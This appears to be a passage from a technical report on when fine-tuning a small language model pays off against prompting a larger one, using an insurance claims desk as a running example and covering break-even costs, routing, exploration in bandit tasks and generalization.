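Putting several cases into one request also spreads the cost of a fixed prompt. With ten claim files per request, each file's share of the 7,500-token prompt is 750 tokens, the same saving as in the caching example. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), the fixed instructions made up 59.5% of the cost of sorting news articles one at a time and 8.4% with 16 articles per request. Accuracy fell sharply when the batches were too large.

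### When the prompted model is much larger

The calculations so far use the same model for both routes, but the alternative to a small tuned model is often a much larger model that needs no training. Suppose the prompted model has 80 billion active parameters and reads the claim file plus the same 7,500 extra tokens, while the tuned model still has 8 billion. The prompted model then uses 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per decision, compared with 3.2 × 10¹³ for the tuned one.

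| Prompted model | Extra prompt | GRPO breaks even after | SFT breaks even after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Processed every time | 31,000 decisions | 11,000 decisions |
| 8 billion parameters | 90% reused | 310,000 | 110,000 |
| 80 billion parameters | Processed every time | 1,700 | 120 |
| 80 billion parameters | 90% reused | 6,300 | 440 |

Caching makes less difference with the larger model, because that model still has to process each new claim file. The break-even number of decisions for SFT is especially low because searching for a prompt on the larger model costs almost as much as training the smaller one.

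Published estimates also give a low break-even number for very small models. *MELABenchv1* (Micallef and Borg, 2025) compared prompted models with tuned models of 126 to 300 million parameters on Maltese-language tasks. Dividing the training costs by the savings per decision gives a break-even point of 140 to 490 decisions against Llama 3 8B, and 1,200 to 4,300 against two 13-billion-parameter models. The higher range is the safer guide, because the paper's estimated cost per decision for Llama is over eight times that for the larger models. The tuned models were also more accurate on almost every task, though most large models perform poorly in Maltese.

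A fair cost comparison has to hold accuracy constant. In *LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a study of models that choose among fixed options, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $2,477 per million decisions and scored 94.4%, while a 4-billion-parameter model cost about $30 but scored only 81.4%. When the small model could reason for up to 4,096 tokens first, it scored 94.8%, one more correct answer than GPT-5.6 Sol out of 231 questions, and its cost rose to $450. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore cost about 5.5 times as much as the small model at nearly equal accuracy, compared with about 80 times as much when the small model answered without reasoning first.

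### Labels usually cost more than compute

*LLM-as-Jev* estimates the cost of its models by scaling a price of $0.20 per million tokens for a 16-billion-parameter model in proportion to FLOPs. At the same rate, the GRPO run in the worked example costs about $24, the SFT run $9 and the extra 7,500 tokens $0.00075 per decision. Training may use hardware less efficiently than this assumes, but the costs would still be small.

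Labels can easily cost a hundred times as much as the compute. If labelling a file with the correct decision costs $0.50, 5,000 files cost $2,500, and recovering that takes 3.3 million decisions at a saving of $0.00075 each. An adjuster who costs $60 an hour and spends five minutes on a file would raise the price to $5 per label and the break-even volume to 33 million decisions. Prompt search also needs labels, but often only a few hundred. Using the desk's settled files may reduce the cost, if someone checks that their outcomes are right.

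Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, make this calculation for typed decision models. These models receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option in a single pass. The audit compares Jev, available only through an API, with Laya, an open-weight model with 322 million parameters that anyone can tune. It gives the break-even volume as

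N* = L × c / p

where L is the number of labels, c is the cost of one label and p is the price of one API decision. Jev charged $0.016 per thousand decisions on a Portuguese test of what a user wanted from a voice assistant. Laya matched its accuracy to within two percentage points after training on 4,000 labels, which took 17 seconds on one GPU. At $0.05 per label, the training pays for itself after 12 million decisions, and at $0.50 after 124 million. The label prices are illustrative, and the formula treats running Laya as free, so the true volumes are higher.

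The number of labels required depends on the task. Laya needed 250 to overtake Jev on the sentiment of financial tweets and 8,000 to match it on news headlines. On political claims with six possible ratings, none of the label counts that Brom and Weigang tried was enough.

List prices from November 2026 lead to a similar conclusion for other hosted models. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) measured the prices and accuracies below. The last column applies the label formula to 5,000 labels at $0.50 each.

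| Hosted model | Price per 1,000 decisions | Accuracy | Decisions needed to repay $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.09 | 75.5% | 28 million |
| GPT-6-Luna, decision version | $0.23 | 75.9% | 11 million |
| GPT-6-Luna | $0.29 | 75.6% | 8.6 million |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.34 | 73.9% | 7.4 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1.73 | 77.4% | 1.4 million |

The claims desk would break even sooner against a large model because its files are long. GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional price in *LLM-as-Jev* was $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At that price, a 9,500-token prompt and a 50-token decision would cost $0.039, so the savings from using a tuned 8-billion-parameter model would cover $2,500 of labels after about 64,000 decisions. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, breaking even would take about 210,000 decisions.

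The price per decision is small compared with the cost of a mistake. If a wrongly paid claim costs 8,000 euros, avoiding one such payment in 10,000 decisions is worth 0.80 euros per decision, about 20 times what the desk would pay for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better accuracy can therefore justify training well below the break-even volume, and a cheaper model can still be a poor choice above it. In *Decision Models for Financial NLP* (2026), GPT-6 Luna cost $0.022 to $0.053 per thousand English sentences, but it found 53% of the sentences that made vague statements about a company's future, while a tuned encoder found 91%.

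### Evaluation, failed runs and retraining

A training budget also has to cover runs that don't produce the deployed model. The $9 reasoning model described earlier came from a series of experiments that cost $798. At the same ratio, a $24 GRPO run would require about $2,100 of compute in total. An insurer that starts from known settings should need fewer attempts, but its first run may still fail because RL is so sensitive to the learning rate.

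Both routes need labelled test files that were not used in the adaptation. With 1,000 test questions, Brom and Weigang could measure the difference between Laya and Jev to within about 1.5 percentage points. A desk that wants to detect a smaller difference needs more files. Most of this cost cancels out of the break-even formula, because the desk would have to test a new prompt too.

A short training run that produces a poor model can have a misleadingly low break-even volume. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) trained a small model to do in one call what had previously taken two. With eight labels, the time saved made up for the training time after about 112 requests, but accuracy was only 55%. With 64 labels, accuracy reached 100% and the break-even volume rose to 283 requests.

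Each retraining adds another training cost, so if the desk retrains every year, it has to reach the break-even volume within a year, although it can reuse many of its old labels. Retraining on a fixed schedule may also be wasteful. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of 9,000 requests in which something changed partway through. The model decided the cases it was confident about and sent the rest to a person. A wrong decision cost 10 units, a human review cost 1, and retraining was free.

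| Change in the stream | Retrain every 3,000 requests | Keep the model, reset the confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New topics | 0.720 units per request | 0.668 |
| Some labels swap meaning | 0.806 | 0.773 |
| New language, little effect on accuracy | 0.466 | 0.413 |

Resetting the threshold was cheaper in all three cases, even though retraining cost nothing. It worked by sending more cases to people, so it suits a desk with adjusters available. After the new topics arrived, the model's own decisions still fell below the 95% accuracy target in 37% of periods with a reset threshold and 83% with scheduled retraining.

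### Idle hardware and latency

An API charges for the tokens a customer uses, but a rented or purchased GPU costs money even when idle. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) estimated that a small open model cost $0.0020 per thousand decisions on a fully occupied GPU, compared with $0.0079 for Jev on the same task. At a quarter of full occupancy, the open model's estimated cost rose to $0.0080, slightly more than Jev's.

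Assumptions about use also drive the results of Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*. They calculate how many months it takes for a company's own hardware to cost less than an API:

months = hardware cost / (monthly API bill − monthly electricity cost)

The study describes 54 scenarios, although its results table contains 45, comparing nine open models with five commercial ones. Models of about 30 billion parameters or fewer break even after 0.3 to 3 months, medium-sized models after 2 to 34, and the largest after 4 to 69. These figures assume that the hardware runs at full capacity for eight hours every working day and produces two output tokens for each input token. They exclude staff and maintenance costs.

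In the study, Qwen3-30B on a $2,000 graphics card breaks even with GPT-5 after 2.5 months. The claims desk would take much longer to break even, because its files are long and the model's answers are short. If the desk sent GPT-5 10,000 files a month, with 2,000 tokens in and 50 out per file, it would pay about $30 a month at the study's prices. The card would take more than five years to pay for itself, not counting electricity. Running a model on the insurer's own hardware may still make sense for privacy, since customers' files would stay in the building.

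Servers can use a busy GPU more efficiently by processing requests in batches. This lowers the cost of both routes, so training can save less. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the break-even volume rose from 283 requests when the server handled one at a time to about 11,115 with batching.

Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, depends on the size of the model and the number of tokens it writes. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* reports a median of 0.4 seconds for decision models with 9 billion parameters on one A100 GPU, and three to four times as long for those with 27 billion. Reasoning adds latency because the model generates its tokens one after another. A second or two could matter for a fraud check at the moment of payment, but hardly matters for a claim that takes days to settle.

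### Several adapters on one base model

Keeping the motor, property and medical adapters on one base model saves memory and reduces idle time. If each line of business alone would keep a GPU busy for 10% of the day, the three together would keep one GPU busy for 30%, and the fixed cost per decision would fall by two-thirds.

Running a rank-16 adapter alongside the base model adds only about 0.5% to the FLOPs per token. However, the server generally cannot reuse a prompt cached with the motor adapter for a medical claim, because each adapter changes the keys and values that the model computes. Each adapter also needs its own labels and tests, so labelling and testing costs grow with every line the insurer adds.

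### Routing easy cases to a small model

The desk does not have to use one model for every file. It can let a small tuned model decide the files on which it is confident and send the others to a larger model. If a share q goes to the larger model, the average cost per decision is

c_small + q × c_large

A tuned 8-billion-parameter model costs $0.0002 per file, and GPT-5.6 Sol costs $0.039. If the tuned model reads every file first and sends 20% of them on to GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost is $0.008 per decision, about 80% less than using GPT-5.6 Sol for everything.

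Mathur, Popuri and colleagues (2026), in *Best of Both Worlds*, tested this arrangement on survey responses at Walmart. They trained the encoder RoBERTa to sort the responses into 16 topics and sent those it classified with a confidence below 0.5 to GPT-3.5. The combination reached an F1 score, which balances missed and false labels, of 97.5%, compared with 96% for RoBERTa alone and 83% for GPT-3.5 alone. It cost 4.4% as much to run as GPT-3.5 alone.

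The labels for RoBERTa cost an estimated $11,000, whereas GPT-3.5 could sort 10,000 responses for $16. At those prices, RoBERTa would have to sort about 7 million responses to recover the cost of its labels. Its higher accuracy was a stronger reason to train it, but GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably narrow the gap.

Routing can cut costs without any tuning. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Jev labelled the texts for which its confidence was high and passed the rest to a Gemini model. The combination had a median score of 0.674, compared with 0.678 for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the second model, the combination scored slightly higher than Haiku alone and cost 27% as much.

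The saving depends on where the desk sets the confidence threshold. A natural choice is the lowest threshold that gives the required accuracy on a set of labelled files, but random variation in those files makes this unreliable. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test with a target of 99% accuracy, a threshold chosen this way missed the target about 40% of the time. A stricter statistical rule missed it in only 1% to 2% of cases, but it sent on more requests:

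| Model that decides first | Requests sent on, simple threshold | Requests sent on, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, not tuned for the task | 15% | 66% |
| Laya, tuned on 11,274 labels | 5% | 15% |

Under the stricter rule, the untuned model left two-thirds of the work to the more expensive second stage. Tuning can therefore save far more in a routed system than one would expect from the two small models' prices alone.

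### When many customers share the hardware

Prices and waiting times also depend on what other customers do. *Supervised Fine-Tuning vs. In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Bergemann, 2026) models a platform that sets the price and has many users sharing limited computing power. Each user chooses a method and how much data to use, and everyone waits longer as total use rises.

The model represents a task as a list of numbers that the user wants to estimate from noisy examples. Pretraining covers some of the directions in which tasks can differ. In-context learning can correct errors only in those directions. SFT can make changes in every direction, but it can also fit noise in the ones that pretraining didn't cover. Without congestion, SFT does better than in-context learning when pretraining covers more than a certain share of the directions, and that share depends on how noisy the examples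 are.

Congestion can reverse this ranking, since SFT takes more computing power than in-context learning. Raising the cost of SFT can at first increase congestion, before users switch to in-context learning. Offering both methods never lowers a platform's maximum profit below what it could earn from in-context learning alone. The share of 21 large platforms that offered both rose from 9.5% in 2021 to 71.4% in 2025, which fits this prediction, though a provider can also withdraw a training service.

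The model is more useful for showing how these forces interact than for setting a budget. It treats language models as linear, and its experiments use GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on linear regression. It does not give an insurer a break-even volume, but it suggests that a break-even calculation based on today's price and waiting time can become wrong even if the insurer's use stays the same.

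### Falling prices

The break-even formula assumes that the saving per decision stays the same. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If the desk's alternative to training is a hosted model, it can keep switching to cheaper ones, so a tuned model saves less each month.

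Suppose the saving per decision starts at s and falls smoothly by a factor of 13 each year, while the desk makes v decisions a year. The total saving after x years is

v × s × (1 − 13⁻ˣ) / ln 13

The desk's total savings never exceed v × s / 2.56, or about 4.7 months of savings at the initial rate, so training can pay for itself only if it costs less than that.

In the earlier comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, recovering the $2,500 spent on labels took 64,000 decisions. At constant prices, a desk handling 50,000 claims a year would break even after about 15 months. If prices fell 13-fold a year, it would never break even, because that would require at least 165,000 claims a year. A desk handling 200,000 claims a year would break even after about eight months instead of four.

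The 13-fold annual fall in prices may not apply to claims decisions, and it is the rate for buyers who keep changing models. If prices fell only threefold a year, total savings would be limited to 11 months' worth at the initial rate, instead of 4.7. A desk that runs the same open model on its own GPU for years benefits little from falling prices, whichever route it takes. Training compute also gets cheaper, which is a reason to postpone a large run, but adjusters' time does not. A well-labelled set of claims keeps more of its value than the model trained on it, because the desk can use the claims to train or test the next model.

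## Comparisons on sequential decision tasks

The break-even calculations assumed that a prompted model and a trained one make equally good decisions, which is often untrue on tasks with many steps. In these tasks, early mistakes affect later decisions, and some relevant facts are hidden. Others can be learned only by trial. For example, a buyer can't find out how reliable a new supplier is without placing an order.

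### Charge or work

Performance on such tasks is often expressed as an optimality gap, the share of the best possible reward that a policy fails to earn:

gap = (best possible reward − reward earned) / best possible reward

If the best ordering policy would earn the warehouse 100,000 euros over 26 weeks and the model's orders earn 85,000, the gap is 15%.

In their Harvard study, Zhang and colleagues used this measure to compare fine-tuning with prompting on a simulated machine with ten energy levels, from 0 to 9. In each period, the machine can work, for a reward of one ninth of its current level, or charge, for a reward of −0.02. Working lowers the level by one with probability p, and charging raises it by one with the same probability, which varies by task. The machine has two charge actions with identical effects, which makes the choice a little harder.

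The researchers computed the best policy for each task by backward induction, starting from the last period and going back to the first. Suppose the machine is at energy level 1 and every action changes the level. With one period left, working earns 0.11 and charging loses 0.02, so the machine should work. With two periods left, charging and then working earns 0.20, while working twice earns only 0.11 because the first period of work drops the level to 0. The right action therefore depends on the time left as well as the energy level.

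The team trained Llama-2-7B with QLoRA on up to 3,200 tasks, using 15 runs of optimal play per task. It then tested this model and the original Llama-2-7B on 100 new tasks. Each model received two optimal runs of the new task, then acted by choosing the most probable action token. The last column of the table gives results for a Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which was trained on the same tasks without any pretraining on text.

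| Horizon | Random actions | Prompted only | Fine-tuned | DPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 periods | 57.6% | 15.9% | 3% | 7% |
| 10 periods | 49.6% | 31.1% | 15% | 26% |
| 15 periods | 46.4% | 43.2% | 15% | 43% |

Prompting helped much less as the horizon grew. It removed 72% of the random policy's gap at horizon 5 but only 7% at horizon 15, while fine-tuning removed 95% at horizon 5 and 68% at horizon 15. Fine-tuning on just 100 tasks brought the gap at horizon 15 down to about 30%. Pretraining on text probably helped too, since DPT did much worse than the fine-tuned model at the longer horizons.

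At longer horizons, much of the fine-tuned model's ability was in its weights. When its two demonstrations showed random instead of optimal play, its gap at horizon 15 rose only from 15% to about 20%, less than half the untrained model's gap with optimal demonstrations. At horizon 5 it relied more on its context, and random demonstrations raised its gap from 3% to about 20%, which is larger than the untrained model's gap with optimal ones.

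### A bound with two sources of error

Zhang and colleagues also derived a limit on how much reward such a model can lose. They analysed a much simpler model, a single attention layer without softmax, that predicts Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the total reward from taking it now and acting optimally afterwards. The analysis assumes every Q-value is a weighted sum of d known features, with different weights for each task. The layer estimates the new task's weights from the demonstrations, much as linear regression would, and the policy picks the action with the highest predicted Q-value.

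If later rewards count as much as early ones, the expected loss satisfies

E[J* − J] ≤ √( C × [ 4T(d + 1)V / K_test + 4(1 + 2d + d²κ)V / K² ] )

Here J* is the reward of the optimal policy, J is the reward of the model's policy and T is the horizon. K_test is the number of demonstrations in the context at test time, and K is the number of training trajectories per task. V is the total variance of the features, and κ measures how unevenly that variance is spread over directions. C is at least 1 and grows if the policy reaches situations where its predictions are less accurate.

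The first term inside the brackets is the error from estimating a new task from few demonstrations. If it dominates, halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations. The second term is a bias left over from training on short sequences, and doubling K halves its contribution. Only the first term grows with the horizon, because in the second the extra training examples in longer trajectories offset the extra decisions. More training data therefore cannot make up for having too few demonstrations.

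The energy experiments do not test this trade-off, because they always used two demonstrations and 15 training trajectories per task. They varied the number of training tasks, which the bound treats as unlimited, so the bound does not explain why the gap fell from 30% to 15%. In the theory, each example also comes with the correct Q-value, but the demonstrations in the experiments included only observations, actions and rewards.

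### Hidden states and uncertain models

In a second version of the task, the model saw the correct energy level with probability q and a wrong one otherwise. At horizon 10, the fine-tuned model's gap was about 9% with perfect readings (q = 1), 10% at q = 0.8 and 16% at q = 0.5. With perfect readings, this version should be the same as the original task, but the gap there was 15% at the same horizon. Differences of a few points between these experiments may therefore mean little.

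A third version also left the rules of the machine uncertain, so the policy had to plan against a set of one, three or five plausible models, as a warehouse manager might plan for several demand forecasts. The planner values the future at α times the worst case plus (1 − α) times the best case, so a higher α means more caution. With full caution (α = 1), the gap rose from 15% with one plausible model to 22% with five. With α = 0.5 it hardly changed, and with α = 0 it fell.

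The fine-tuned model also performed well with parameters outside its training range. After training with p between 0.5 and 1, it had gaps of 0%, 6% and 7% at the three horizons when p was between 0.3 and 0.5. These gaps are smaller than those within the training range. The researchers suggest that the new tasks may be easier because the energy level changes less often. For a model trained at q = 0.8, the gap stayed at around 10% when q was 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9. All of these tests changed a parameter in a task the model had been trained on, which is a much smaller shift than a new environment.

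Zhang and colleagues report prompt-only gaps for just the fully observed task. Their results on the other two versions show that fine-tuning works with hidden states and uncertain models, and that it outperforms DPT, but they do not show how much fine-tuning improves on prompting.

The same is true of Darkroom, a 10 × 10 grid with an invisible goal, where the fine-tuned model achieved 95% of the maximum reward on 20 new goals. The demonstrations came from a policy with access to the goal's location, so the model could infer the location from the examples without searching.

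### The oracle and the baseline

The training labels came from an oracle, a procedure that computes the optimal action. This is possible in a simulation whose rules are known, but the records of a real warehouse show what the manager ordered, which may not have been the best order. The same problem arises in medicine, where the researchers want to apply their method to treatment decisions from health records. They have tested it only on synthetic tasks.

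The new tasks also needed an oracle, since each came with two runs of optimal play. Anyone who can compute those runs already has the policy and does not need a language model to imitate it. The method would be more useful if runs by a good human manager could replace them. The results with random demonstrations suggest that the fine-tuned model can tolerate some loss of demonstration quality, at least at longer horizons.

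The prompted baseline was also weak, since Llama-2-7B dates from 2023 and had to name an action without reasoning first. Reasoning can make a large difference for a stronger model. In *PROOF-Gen* (2026), GPT-5.1 was tested on 300 multi-turn telecom tasks that GPT-4o had failed, and it solved 14.7% without reasoning and 83.3% with high reasoning effort. Llama-2-7B would probably gain far less. Still, the Harvard result is best read as evidence that fine-tuning helps a small model that acts without reasoning. It leaves open whether a fine-tuned small model would beat a current reasoning model given the same two demonstrations.

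### Exploring from context alone

The demonstrations in the energy task showed the model what to do. Without them, an agent has to gather its own information. Researchers usually study this with multi-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Regret is the reward lost compared with always picking the best arm.

A greedy agent picks whichever arm has the best average so far. The Upper Confidence Bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus for arms it has rarely tried. In a common version, each arm's score is

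average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of picks so far and n is the number of times the agent has picked this arm. Suppose a warehouse has placed 20 orders. Supplier A delivered 9 of 15 on time and supplier B 2 of 5. A greedy manager returns to A, which has an average of 0.6 against 0.4. With the bonus, A scores 1.23 and B scores 1.49, so UCB tries B again, because five orders are too few to rule it out.

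Early language models explored badly. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit with five arms, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 permanently stopped picking the best arm in more than 60% of its runs. Across all the prompt designs, only one set-up explored reliably. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, step-by-step reasoning and a program-computed summary of each arm's average reward, and it failed when the summary was removed.

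*Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) reports a similar weakness in GPT-4-era models on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The models kept returning to cells they had already searched, while a conventional RL agent eventually learned to solve the task.

### Three failures and what training repaired

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied why Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters make poor decisions. The first cause they found was greediness. On bandits with ten arms, the smallest model tried only 40% of the arms in 50 steps and the two larger ones tried 65%, even with step-by-step reasoning. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%.

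The second was frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the context, even if it earns a low reward. After many repetitions of one action, the 2-billion-parameter model chose it 96% of the time. The largest model, though still greedy, did so only 14% of the time.

The third was the knowing-doing gap, in which a model works out the right action and then takes a different one. The team asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute the scores and act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it picked that arm only 21% of the time and the best arm among those it had already tried 58% of the time.

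The team then trained the smaller models with RL on their own reasoning, with rewards from the bandit. The table shows the effect on the smallest model and includes separate training runs on Tic-tac-toe, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1.

| Gemma2-2B | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ten arms tried | 40% | about 52% |
| Picks of the most frequent action, after up to 10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
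| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a strong search program | −0.95 | 0.0 |

RL reduced greediness and frequency bias, but the model still left nearly half the arms untried and copied actions that appeared many times in the context. Adding a reward for picking a new arm during training raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%.

Two simpler remedies worked at least as well on the bandits. SFT on 32,000 runs of UCB brought the small model's regret close to UCB's. The other remedy, which needed no training, was to have the agent try every arm once before the model chose freely. This gave the largest improvement of any exploration method in the study, and the 27-billion-parameter model almost matched UCB once it had some information about every arm. A warehouse that wants to compare ten suppliers could likewise let a simple program schedule one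 trial order with each.

There is less evidence that training closes the knowing-doing gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) applied a similar test to a 7-billion-parameter agent trained to read scientific papers. When the agent reasoned correctly, it acted on that reasoning 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But its reasoning was correct in only 16.5% of steps, so most of its errors were in its reasoning. The training method may also affect how well exploration transfers to other tasks. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), bandit policies trained with RL transferred more reliably to other kinds of bandit than those trained with SFT.

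### Do current models still explore badly?

Newer models handle simple bandits well when the arms have meaningless names. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three arms and a running summary of average rewards. They measured regret on a scale from 0, for always picking the best arm, to 1, for always picking the worst. With random strings as arm names, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 to 0.16, and UCB scored 0.15.

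Giving the options meaningful names changed the results. When the best arm was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00 in the plain bandit task. When those two names were swapped, its regret rose to 0.79. Gemini was harder to mislead, but in a clothing-recommendation task its regret still rose from 0.07 to 0.56 when the names suggested the wrong item. A warning about misleading names usually helped when the names were misleading and hurt when they were accurate. Each condition had only ten runs, so the exact figures are uncertain, but Qwen's increase is too large to put down to chance. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake by favouring a supplier called Premium Parts because of its name.

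Larger models have trouble with a harder version of the problem. In *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), the agent searches 160,000 candidate proteins with at most 60 noisy measurements, and can use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. The table shows how often five models re-tested candidates and the true value of their final choices, where 8.76 is the best possible. The scripted rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far.

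| Agent | Re-tests, generated data | Final choice | Re-tests, real protein GB1 | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

On the generated data, every model chose a worse candidate than the scripted rule did. The differences are small, and the rule had an advantage because Karim and Keon set its re-testing rate after seeing which rate worked best. The differences on GB1 are much larger. DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. GPT-6.1 Sol did about as well as the rule.

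Changing the context again recovered much of the lost performance. A list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in the three models that re-tested too often, and on GB1 it closed most of the gap between the two weakest models and the scripted rule. A summary of past readings, which GPT-4 had needed in 2024, changed the re-testing rate by at most five percentage points. The models had no tools and no memory beyond the history in their prompts, so the results may understate what an agent with those aids could do.

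The best models seem to have less trouble keeping track of a hidden state. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests models on text or image versions of laboratory tasks for rodents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7% overall, above the rodents' average of 78.9%. It solved every trial of the radial arm maze, in which an animal has to remember which arms it has already visited, while no open-weight model in the test solved more than 10%. Prompting a frontier model can thus succeed where the GPT-4-era models kept retracing their steps. On the shuttle-box task, however, the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 95%, while most frontier models reached only 10% to 40%.

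### A skill bank against GRPO

Bandit experiments test how a model uses the history of one task. An agent can also carry written lessons from one task to the next. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach directly with RL on the same model. The tasks are physics puzzles in which the agent places a red ball in a scene to achieve a goal, such as knocking a green ball off a platform. The agent has up to 25 turns to inspect the scene and try placements in a simulator.

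The researchers' in-context method, HExA, uses a second model to read each batch of attempts and update a skill bank of strategies and common mistakes. A typical entry gives a rule, such as where to drop the ball first, and says when it applies. The highest-scoring entries go into the agent's context for the next batch. The researchers tested HExA and GRPO on Qwen-2.5-3B with 50 training puzzles at each of two levels.

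| Qwen-2.5-3B | Down to Earth | Two Body Problem |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 3% | 0% |
| Skill bank, after 50 puzzles | 23.3% | 12% |
| GRPO, after 50 puzzles | 20% | 6% |
| GRPO, best result in six passes | 100% | 56% |
| GRPO with the skill bank in the prompt, best result | 100% | 100% |

The skill bank was slightly ahead after one pass over the puzzles, though its 3.3-point lead on the first level could be due to chance. Counting puzzles understates the skill bank's efficiency, because GRPO made four attempts at each one. GRPO caught up after 3.2 times as much interaction on the first level and 1.5 times as much on the second. It solved all the Down to Earth test puzzles by its fifth pass, after about 1,000 attempts. That is very few for RL, probably because the puzzles within a level are so alike.

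The last row shows that the two methods can complement each other. After the first pass, the model with the skill bank in its prompt did worse than plain GRPO, at 6% and 0%, perhaps because it had to adjust to a longer prompt. By the fourth pass it solved every Two Body Problem puzzle, while plain GRPO levelled off at 40% to 50%.

Written lessons are therefore a reasonable first choice for an agent with a few dozen practice runs, but RL can improve performance much more if the agent has a simulator that takes little compute to run. The skill bank also works on models whose weights the user cannot change. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 6% to 100% on one of the two hardest levels and from 0% to 76% on the other.

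Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when it had the lessons in the skill bank and could also experiment on the new puzzle. On the same two levels, it solved 11% and 20% of the puzzles when it could experiment but had no skill bank. With the bank and a long time to reason, but no simulator, it solved 42% and 48%. When it could also try placements and was told only whether each one worked, it solved 90% on both levels.

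## Performance on new tasks and environments

The agents with the skill bank faced new puzzles, but of the same types they had practised on. A claims model may face other kinds of novelty. It may need to draw a new conclusion from facts it already has, such as which garages one family owns when the records list only each garage's owner. It may face a changed rule, or a five-car pile-up after adapting to two-car collisions. The insurer may also move it to software with different screens and actions. Post-training and in-context adaptation compare differently in each situation, so a result from one situation is weak evidence about the others.

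### New conclusions from known facts

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with giving it the same documents as context. The test questions had answers that followed from the documents but did not appear in them.

One dataset contains 3,600 short descriptions of fictional celebrities. A training sentence might state that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. The model is then tested on who directed the film, and must give the right name a higher probability than three wrong ones. With the whole dataset in its context, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, its accuracy was near zero, worse than guessing, because it always gave a higher probability to other celebrities' names that had followed a description in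 training.

The SFT loss explains this failure, because a sentence that starts with the name trains the model to produce the description from the name, but not the name from the description. When the sentence is in the context, the model can do both.

The team's other main datasets used invented words, so that knowledge from pretraining could not help:

- A set of 100 comparisons included statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model had to decide whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Context beat fine-tuning, but by less than on the celebrities.
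- In 69 syllogisms, the model read that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then chose among six statements about troff and yomp. Fine-tuning did better than chance, and context did much better than fine-tuning.
- A set of 2,200 short articles described 110 categories of animals and objects. Context was ahead on reversals and syllogisms. It helped very little when the articles gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else.

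Both methods use the same model and, with one exception, the same data. For the largest datasets, only an eighth of the documents went into the context, because the model performed worse with long contexts. The in-context method therefore had less information there, but also less interference. The main limitation is that all the results come from one model, released in 2024.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by putting the training data in the model's context, asking the model to write down what followed from it, and adding those conclusions to the training set. They used one prompt to get rephrasings and reversals of a single sentence, and another, which included the whole dataset, to get conclusions that linked one document to the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set did about as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test and better on many of the other tests. An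 insurer could do the same by having a model list each family's garages from its ownership records and adding the lists to the training data.

Rules are harder to train in than facts. In *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025), a model trained first on the code of some short functions with worked examples, then on the code of new functions alone. For Qwen3-14B, training on one piece of code was as effective as training on up to 100 worked examples of the same function. But the model followed rules learned in training less reliably than rules in its context, and it learned rules better from code than from ordinary language. Insurance policy terms are written in ordinary language, so an insurer has good reason to keep them in the context.

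### The same task with changed rules

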